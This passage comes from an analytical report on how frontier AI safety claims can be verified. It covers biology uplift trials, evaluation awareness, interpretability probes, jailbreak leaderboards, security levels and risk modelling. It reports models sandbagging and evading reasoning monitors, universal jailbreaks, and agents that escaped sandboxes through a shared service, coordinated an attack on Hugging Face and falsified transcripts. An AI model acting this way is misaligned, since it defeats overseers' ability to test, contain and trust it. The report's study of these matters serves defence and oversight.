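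The biology results for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are hard to interpret for this reason. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests and slightly better on others. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. It is also possible that the evaluators tested different skills. Sequitur could investigate by running OpenAI's tests with its own prompts and tools. A sharp rise in scores would mean that OpenAI's elicitation was too weak.

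### A biology trial with 153 novices

Even a fully elicited model may do well on a test but be little help to a real person. Language models outperform experts on some written biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this translates into success in a laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

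The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a stock list that included irrelevant materials. The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They were handling pipettes, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was whether a person completed the middle three. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

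The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters did not limit the AI group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
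| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (about 1.02 to 1.60) |
| Completed all three core tasks, estimated by pooling data from all five tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Success on a typical task of this kind, from the same pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

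The two approximate intervals come from a standard calculation on the counts. The last two rows come from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

The main result shows no significant effect (P = 0.759), but it is very imprecise. The interval ranges from AI access cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The internet group's completion rate was 6.6%, so the upper end would be a rate of about 17%.

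Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI access grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on this task was significant only among people who attended nearly every session, and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. When they divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

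The chat records help explain the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Elicitation was also uneven, with 40% of the AI group never uploading an image, but people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial can't show whether benchmarks exaggerate the models' usefulness or these novices used them badly.

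In a Model Report, the null result supports a claim that a model falls below a risk tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats under Measure 4.1. This holds only for the mid-2025 models in the trial, and only if the tier is set above an increase of about 2.6 times in novices' chance of success. A developer that set its tier at a doubling could not use the trial to show that its model falls below that tier.

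The result doesn't cover trained biologists, or novices with more time or better tools. It also doesn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models tested are now a year and a half old. OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra in its High category for biological and chemical capabilities, and a null result for o3 is no reason to lower that rating.

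A repeat with current models would need a larger sample, about 350 people in each group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. This estimate uses the same kind of calculation that Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial. Measuring progress through the steps would require fewer people, but a developer would then have to argue that getting further makes eventual success more likely. Time is also a problem, because the paper appeared six months after the trial ended, and by then the companies had released newer models.

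### Evaluation awareness

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model says it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a rate of about 13% for that model in September 2025. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop could mean that the later model recognises fewer tests, or just that it mentions them less. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning,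 and less likely to include incriminating information there.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same as its predecessor's, but the same score is weaker evidence when the model recognises more of the tests. According to Transformer, Apollo had already said that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

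Anthropic studied whether recognising a test changes the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by looking inside the model. It found internal patterns that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" and had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Even with the patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects a fairly harmless mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model more likely to draw on its ethical principles. Even so, the test results made the model look better behaved than it would be when it did not treat the situation as a test.

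A developer can partly fix this problem by making tests resemble real use. The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues does this by having a new model continue real conversations. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised standard evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time, but recognised the simulation as a test only 5.12% of the time, close to the 5.38% rate at which it mistook real use for a test. Williams and colleagues also found that simulations based on public chat collections still gave useful predictions, so outside researchers could run them without a company's private records.

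OpenAI has used a similar approach for agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such simulations provide better evidence about everyday work than invented scenarios do, but weak evidence about rare opportunities, such as a chance for a model to copy itself, because past conversations and tasks contain few of them. Testers have to invent those situations, and the model may then recognise them as tests.

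### Claims about hidden objectives

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued that this limitation is fundamental for claims about hidden objectives, because better prompts or more trials can't reveal an objective that a model conceals perfectly. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

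They still accept behavioural tests for measuring bias and robustness, and for showing that a capability is present. One genuine success proves a capability. Behavioural tests can also measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, as the deployment simulations showed. Showing that a capability is absent is harder, because a model that sandbags looks the same as one that can't do the task.

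The argument about hidden objectives is strongest against a claim that tests prove a model has none. Tests can still provide some evidence if the model conceals its objective imperfectly. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the tests would expose such an objective half the time. A clean result lowers the probability to about 5%. If the tests would expose it only one time in 20, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.5%. Evaluation awareness makes detection less likely. Developers can estimate the detection rate by training hidden objectives into models and asking testers to find them, although a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

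Seth and Sankarapu also argue that laws now require claims that tests can't support. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and other governance documents, but checked only four against the original text. Their strongest example, California's SB 53, doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that meeting the letter of a law differs from verifying a claim. Their argument therefore applies mainly to what developers write in their justifications. A developer who wrote "this model has no hidden objectives" in a Model Report on the basis of behavioural tests would be claiming too much.

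One objection is that developers can limit harm even if a model has a hidden objective, for example by restricting what it can do without approval. Seth and Sankarapu reply that limiting harm is a separate matter from whether the model itself can be trusted. But a safety case needs only one adequate argument, so a developer that relied on controls would not have to make the harder claim that the model can be trusted.

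### Evidence from model internals

Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators should also examine a model's internal activity. They want a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

- A linear probe predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt is one that the model should refuse.
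- Activation patching changes parts of that activity to find out which parts cause the refusals.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training checks that the relevant pattern appeared during that training.

An independent verifier would repeat all three inside a secure computing environment, without taking possession of the model's weights. Beforehand, the verifier or another independent body would set minimum standards, such as an AUROC score of at least 0.95 for the probe (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It would also set a computing budget, perhaps the equivalent of one day on a single high-end chip. The verifier would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the developer's findings.

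The pilot is unusually specific for a policy proposal, but it doesn't fit the problem that motivated it. It covers only claims that a verifier can check against a set of test examples, such as "The model refuses these requests", and behavioural tests can already check much of that claim. It excludes "The model has no hidden objective" because nobody has a set of examples that would settle it. The pilot could show why a model refuses, which is useful for judging whether the refusals will continue in other settings, but it wouldn't help verify claims about hidden objectives.

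The evidence that internal methods work is promising but narrow. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data. In another study, researchers used a probe to track a model's internal tendency to refuse and found that this tendency dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning, which a tester who read only the answer would not have seen.

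The deception probes that caught nearly all deceptive responses are harder to use outside tests, because most of their alarms could be false. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe flags about 100 honest responses in every 10,000. If only one response in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the alarms are false. Researchers can investigate 100 alarms after a test, but not the millions that a popular service would produce. The probes were also trained and tested on deception that researchers had set up themselves, so their accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of deception.

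Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, have performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and in one comparison did no better than random baselines. Model size also limits what verifiers can do. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could now run probes and small patching experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching in a secure environment on models above 405 billion as aspirational.

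At present, this evidence may be more useful for checking whether a good behavioural result depends on the model recognising the test than for proving that the model is aligned. Anthropic used it this way in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment and found that the model's good result depended partly on recognising the test. Whenever a developer relies on alignment tests, a regulator could ask it to run the same check and report the rate of misbehaviour both normally and with test recognition suppressed. A large difference would be a defeater for the developer's claim. A small difference would remove only one reason for doubt, since the researchers may not have suppressed every relevant pattern.

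Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if behavioural tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release, or if probes and patching proved no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. If the pilot fails, they want regulators to narrow the claims they ask for rather than accept weaker proof.

### Tested and deployed versions

Even a valid test may not reflect the model people use, because developers update models after release, offer them with different settings and build them into new products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of the month had added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously has opportunities to cause harm that a chatbot lacks.

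Tests can also differ in the settings they use. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and capabilities at the highest, to find an upper limit. Each choice is reasonable, but a safety case might argue that a model could help with an attack but would refuse to. The evidence for its capability and for its refusal would then come from different settings, so the developer would also need to measure refusals at the highest setting.

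Sometimes a developer tests one model and applies the results to another. An unofficial summary by 4o4-ai quotes OpenAI as generally treating GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could change the risk. The summary does not give the evidence for applying the other results to Pro.

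The error on "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's deployment simulation showed that the environment matters as much as the model. Test scores can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly.

OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public product. The results give a cautious estimate of the product's safety if the filters work, but they don't show whether the filters work. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its graders, data and policies change. A developer that wants "similarly safe or safer" status under the Code should therefore test the old and new models under the same conditions, which requires having kept the old one.

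Developers can narrow most of these gaps with little effort. They can record the exact version, settings, tools and filters with every result, and list the changes that would make the result invalid. After release, they can repeat a small sample of the tests on the live product to catch unexpected changes in behaviour.

### Secret models and secret tests

An outsider often can't check any of these assumptions, because the developer keeps both the model and the test private. Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since published questions can end up in training data and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that this is the reverse of normal science, because researchers can usually rerun a minor result about image recognition but not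 the tests behind a claim that a model is safe to release.

One index gave major developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. Even relatively open releases leave gaps. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and outside organisations evaluated the model. But key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

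Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, each limiting how strong a claim can be. If publication is safe, researchers release the prompts, code and scoring rules, and can make an ordinary scientific claim. If publication would be dangerous, approved reviewers see the material in confidence, and the claim can be strong but qualified. If even confidential review is impossible, researchers can describe the result as background but can't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

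The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but the principle would work better for system cards and reports to regulators, where developers make most of these claims. The AI Office could act as the confidential reviewer, since the Code already lists giving the Office data and code as a way to demonstrate reproducibility. The Office could also refuse to count a threshold claim if the developer would not let anyone repeat the test. Review would be difficult for the most sensitive biology tests, which might need reviewers with security clearance.

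Repeating a test exactly can reveal scoring errors or a lucky result, but not that the model recognised the test, because it will probably recognise it again. Checking for this requires an outside team with access to the model and permission to write its own test of the same property. Sequitur's biology evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to this, and its disagreement with OpenAI's results was more informative than a matching score on the same questions would have been.

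## Showing that safeguards and security measures work

If tests can't rule out that a model could help someone make a weapon, the developer can't make an inability argument and has to rely on protections instead. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

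A requirement for a safeguard or security measure often combines the claim that the measure is in place with the claim that it achieves its purpose. An inspector can verify the first by checking settings, records and machines. Testing the second requires attacking the measure, and the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and access.

AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows the difference between these two claims. AISI looked for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's protections that works across a wide range of harmful requests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, its experts developed one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration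 problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. An inspector could have confirmed that the new safeguards were running, but AISI could not tell whether they would have stopped the jailbreak.

### What the Code requires of safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. The developer must take into account how it releases the model. A filter on its servers doesn't protect a model that anyone can download, because users can run the model without the filter. The measure lists eight kinds of safeguard, from cleaning the training data to limiting access to vetted users. It doesn't give a failure rate or a number of hours that would count as sufficiently robust.

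Under Appendix 3.3, the more a developer's decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests of that safeguard must be. For example, a developer needs a lot of evidence about its filters if it argues that they stop misuse of a model capable of helping with a weapon, but little if it argues that the model is incapable of helping.

The tests must account for three things. The first is whether the safeguards work as planned, which a developer can check by sending obviously harmful requests and counting how many get through. The second is whether anyone can bypass, disable or subvert the safeguards, or already has. Checking this requires skilled attackers and records of past incidents. The third is how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective, which requires a forecast.

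The Model Report must describe every safeguard, its limitations and how it meets Measure 5.1. It must also compare the risk when the safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. Samwald and colleagues let the developer choose how to measure the safeguards' effect.

### Success rates, hours and repairs

An attack's success rate and the time testers needed to find it can give very different impressions of progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. The success rate of the best attack on biological safeguards fell only from 98% on the earlier system to 89% on the later one, but the time an expert needed to break the safeguards rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

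The tester spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the later system required a new attack. An expert unaware of that weakness might have taken much longer, so the ratio partly reflects what the tester happened to know.

It also comes from one break of each system. If an expert's chance of success is the same in every hour of work, a single break after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time to a break of about 2 to 280 hours. Using several teams would narrow this range, but they would have to avoid sharing what they found.

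A single figure for a whole model can hide large differences between subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found gaps within a single category, where some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer that tested its biological safeguards on 20 requests could miss such a gap, which is why Appendix 3.3 calls for breadth as well as depth.

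More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed improvements in resistance to engineering effort. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model has stronger safeguards just because it is more capable.

Time to repair also matters, because an attacker can reuse a working jailbreak until the developer blocks it. This period should run from when the developer learns of the attack until testers repeat it, along with close variants, and fail. For GPT-5.5, AISI could not establish an end date, even though OpenAI had responded. For a downloadable model, there may be no repair, because the developer can't update copies that other people hold.

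None of these measures shows how much harm an attack would cause. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's answer may be wrong, or useless to a novice, so estimating expected harm requires further evidence.

### Why different teams get different results

Attacking several models under the same conditions is one way to make safeguard tests comparable. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 components and randomly recombined these into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team ran the attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and used two rounds of screening to drop attacks that rarely worked. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests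 in any one of these five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

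The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be an accident of testing. One red-teamer's skill in choosing which components to combine also had a large effect, making an attack on Grok 12 times as likely to be universal and an attack on Gemini 26 times as likely. If one developer had used random attacks and another had hired this red-teamer, their results would not have been comparable even for the same model.

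Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because by the zero-failure bound, up to about 0.3% of all combinations might still be universal. The attack components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work. The costs are also calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices.

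The automated grader is another source of error. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human judgements of 600 responses, it had missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread evenly, because the older Grok 4.3 had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology, but they could partly explain why Grok 4.5 had none. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not change the ranking of the models. That seems right given the size of the gap, but a safety case for a single model would need a more accurate grader.

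FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber, where AISI had found one in six hours. There are several possible explanations:

- AISI's experts developed a new attack for this model, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks and left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.
- OpenAI had probably changed the safeguards by the time FAR.AI tested them.
- The two teams used different sets of harmful requests.

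Repeating AISI's attack on the version that FAR.AI tested would show whether OpenAI's repair had worked. Without that test, a developer could submit either result under Measure 5.1 and describe it accurately. A useful report should therefore also include the testers' experience, the hours they spent, the version they attacked, their definition of success, the grader's error rate and the testers' access. Access matters because a tester with a protected account has an easier job than a criminal whose account the company closes after a few suspicious requests.

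*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the project, criticizes developers for usually comparing a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Such comparisons can be misleading. For example, Grok 4.5 looked like an improvement on Grok 4.3 in biology, where it had no universal jailbreaks, but in every other domain it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

FAR.AI proposes its set of attacks as a minimum standard, "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that fails can't resist attacks that other companies already block, which is strong evidence that it is not "sufficiently robust". Passing doesn't show that a model is robust enough, because a determined attacker would also try attacks outside the set.

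### Testing against the Security Goal

Safeguards against misuse restrict what people can get a model to do, while security measures stop people from stealing or tampering with it. Under Measure 6.1, the developer must define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security measures should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others the developer expects. The controls in Appendix 4, or their substitutes, must meet this goal.

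The Code's glossary defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with extensive attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

This goal is almost a specification for a test. Ten people working full time for four months would put in about 6,400 hours. Four testers working for two weeks would put in 320, or 5%. If the testers reach the model's parameters, the developer has not met its goal. If they fail, the developer still doesn't know what the other 95% of the effort would have found.

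A developer could pay for a full-scale attempt, since €1 million is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But hired testers can't bribe or threaten employees, and they may lack the infrastructure that attackers have under the definition. A single attempt can also fail by chance. If attackers of this kind would succeed 30% of the time, even a perfectly realistic test attack would fail 70% of the time and make the company look secure.

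Testers with limited time can learn more by starting with access that real attackers would first have to gain, such as an ordinary employee's laptop. If they can't get to the model's parameters from there, outsiders with similar skill and time would probably fail too. This wouldn't test the outer defences, but the developer could test those separately.

Appendix 4.5 lists the assurance measures developers must take, including frequent red-teaming, rewards for members of the public who find flaws, tests of employees' integrity, software that detects intrusions, and a team to respond to alerts. Most of these measures are more informative than checking that a control exists. But the appendix requires red-teaming only "as appropriate" and sets no minimum for its length or the testers' skill, so a one-week exercise could count as much as a four-month one. It requires independent outside reviews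 only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

The developer still has to explain in the Model Report how its controls meet the Security Goal. The explanation needs to follow the routes that a team of ten professionals with several months might take, and give evidence that the team would fail on each. A list of controls isn't enough, because each control stops only some methods. For example, installing software updates promptly closes known flaws, but the team could look for unknown ones.

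### RAND's security levels and ordinary certificates

For guidance on this explanation, the Code mentions *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop. The first is meant to stop amateurs who spend a few days on an attack. The third covers insiders and criminal groups, and its attackers match the Code's outside attackers almost exactly, except that their budget is in dollars instead of euros. The fourth assumes about 100 people working for a year with $10 million and the resources of a state. The fifth assumes about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion.

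A developer that met the Code's minimum Security Goal would therefore be at about RAND's third level, which gives no assurance against attack by a capable state. But the Code also requires the goal to include "other expected threat actors", so a developer whose model would interest an intelligence service should aim for a higher level.

Two ordinary security schemes, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, don't specify how capable an attacker a company's controls must stop. To certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, an auditor checks that it has a working system for identifying and managing its security risks, within a scope that the company defines. For a Type 2 report under SOC 2, an American scheme, an accountant tests whether the company's controls operated as described over a period of months. These audits can uncover problems such as former employees who still have access.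 But a company could pass both with controls designed to stop a lone criminal, or choose a scope that leaves out the computers where it trains new models.

RAND's levels, by contrast, specify the attacker, but no standard test establishes that a company has reached a given level. RAND recommends controls for each level, drawing largely on expert judgement. A company could have every control for the third level without having shown that an attack by ten professionals would fail. It could use an audit to show that the controls are in place and operating, and an attack on the scale RAND describes to test whether they are enough.

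### Sandboxes that did not hold

Appendix 4.4 requires developers to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of their control, using "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". OpenAI had sandboxes in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI explains in its technical report that each run had its own isolated container. Many runs had no internet access, and agents could install software only through an internal service. An inspector could have confirmed that these sandboxes existed, even though they did not prevent the break-in.

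The weak point was the installation service, which agents in different containers could all access. They used it to leave messages for each other and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. They published their findings through METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their review covered about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the account of how the isolation should have worked comes from OpenAI itself.

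| What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs could not communicate | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Agents without internet permission stayed offline | Agents reached the internet by 26 May, and again on 8 July after repairs |
| Monitoring would reveal suspicious activity | An alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation, and OpenAI discovered the July activity only after another alert on 19 July |
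| Transcripts recorded what each agent did | About 7% contained some falsified actions, all of them small tests in the cases the researchers found |

Anyone checking a requirement for sandboxes would need to examine the container and every service that a model can reach from inside it, and look for connections between sandboxes. Testing one agent in one container would not have revealed what hundreds of agents could do with a shared service.

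The repair in early July shows why a developer has to test the whole sandbox again after fixing it. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared login details from new runs, blocked the known weaknesses and restricted what agents could request. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and were back on the internet. Repeating the earlier attack would have shown that OpenAI had closed that route, but the sandbox still had others.

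The tasks in such a test matter too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent with a solvable task has little reason to look for a way out, so a test that used only solvable tasks could make a weak sandbox look strong. A realistic test would include impossible tasks, long runs and many agents working at once.

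A test of a sandbox should include the people who respond to alerts and a rule for when they must stop a run, because detection is of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June alert to agents using the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had also seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

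The falsified transcripts make the evidence less reliable, because if a model can alter the record of its actions, a clean record doesn't prove that the sandbox held. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of large-scale falsification, but acknowledge that the most successful falsification might leave no trace. Developers can reduce this risk by recording network traffic on separate machines that the agents can't reach.

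OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk and colleagues think the filters on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. Capability tests often require switching off safeguards, so a sandbox has to be strongest when the developer has removed other protections. Outside evaluators have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute has disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

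The wording of Appendix 4.4 also leaves a gap. Its sandbox objective concerns a model copying itself out, so a developer could argue that agents that broke into another company without taking their own parameters with them had not defeated that objective. The AI Office could cite in reply the Code's rule that measures be read in light of their purpose.

After the incident, OpenAI blocked outbound connections from its research sandboxes and removed the installation service from that environment. It also concluded that it is not enough to establish a security guarantee once, because systems change quickly and small changes can combine to open a gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI recommends that companies continuously attack their own defences with AI agents. For a sandbox,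 these agents should be at least as capable as the models it will hold, and the developer should repeat the test before using the sandbox for a more capable model.

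## From test results to an estimate of risk

The Code allows a developer to release a model only if the risk is acceptable, but tests produce scores, failure rates and hours of effort, not amounts of harm. A risk model connects test results to risk by describing one way an AI model could lead to harm, splitting it into steps, and estimating how much the AI model changes each step. In a safety case, the resulting estimate is evidence for the claim that the risk is low enough.

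The technique comes from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it on a large scale in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. It is new to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have often developed scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measure doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on what would qualify.

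### The formula

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. If an attack has several steps and all of them must succeed,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps completes the next one. Some steps can be done in more than one way. If phishing works 12% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 9% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20%.

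The modeller does the calculation twice, first assuming that attackers have no useful AI and then assuming that they have the AI model. The difference between the two results, summed over all the scenarios, is the harm that the AI model contributes.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Criminals break into companies' networks and demand a ransom.

| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
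|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then installing working malware | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of then reaching important machines | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking them | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4.8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 20 | 72 |
| Yearly harm, at $2 million per attack | $40 million | $144 million |

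The AI model adds $104 million a year. No single input rose by more than 60%, but the increases multiply, so the total is 3.6 times as high.

Suppose the developer has decided to tolerate up to $100 million of added harm. The AI model then narrowly fails. But if it attracts no new attackers, attempts stay at 1,000 and it adds $56 million of harm, so it passes easily. If attempts rise to 5,000, it adds $440 million. The model passes only if attempts stay below about 1,460, and no test of the model can establish how many criminals will try.

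An expected value also doesn't show how large the individual events are. An extra $104 million a year could mean 52 more attacks costing $2 million each, or a 1% chance of a single disaster costing $10.4 billion. California's SB 53 would treat these differently, because it defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Buhl and colleagues avoided this problem in their safety-case sketch by stating the top claim as the probability of an event above a certain size.

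Even the harm that would occur without AI is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

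### From benchmark scores to probabilities

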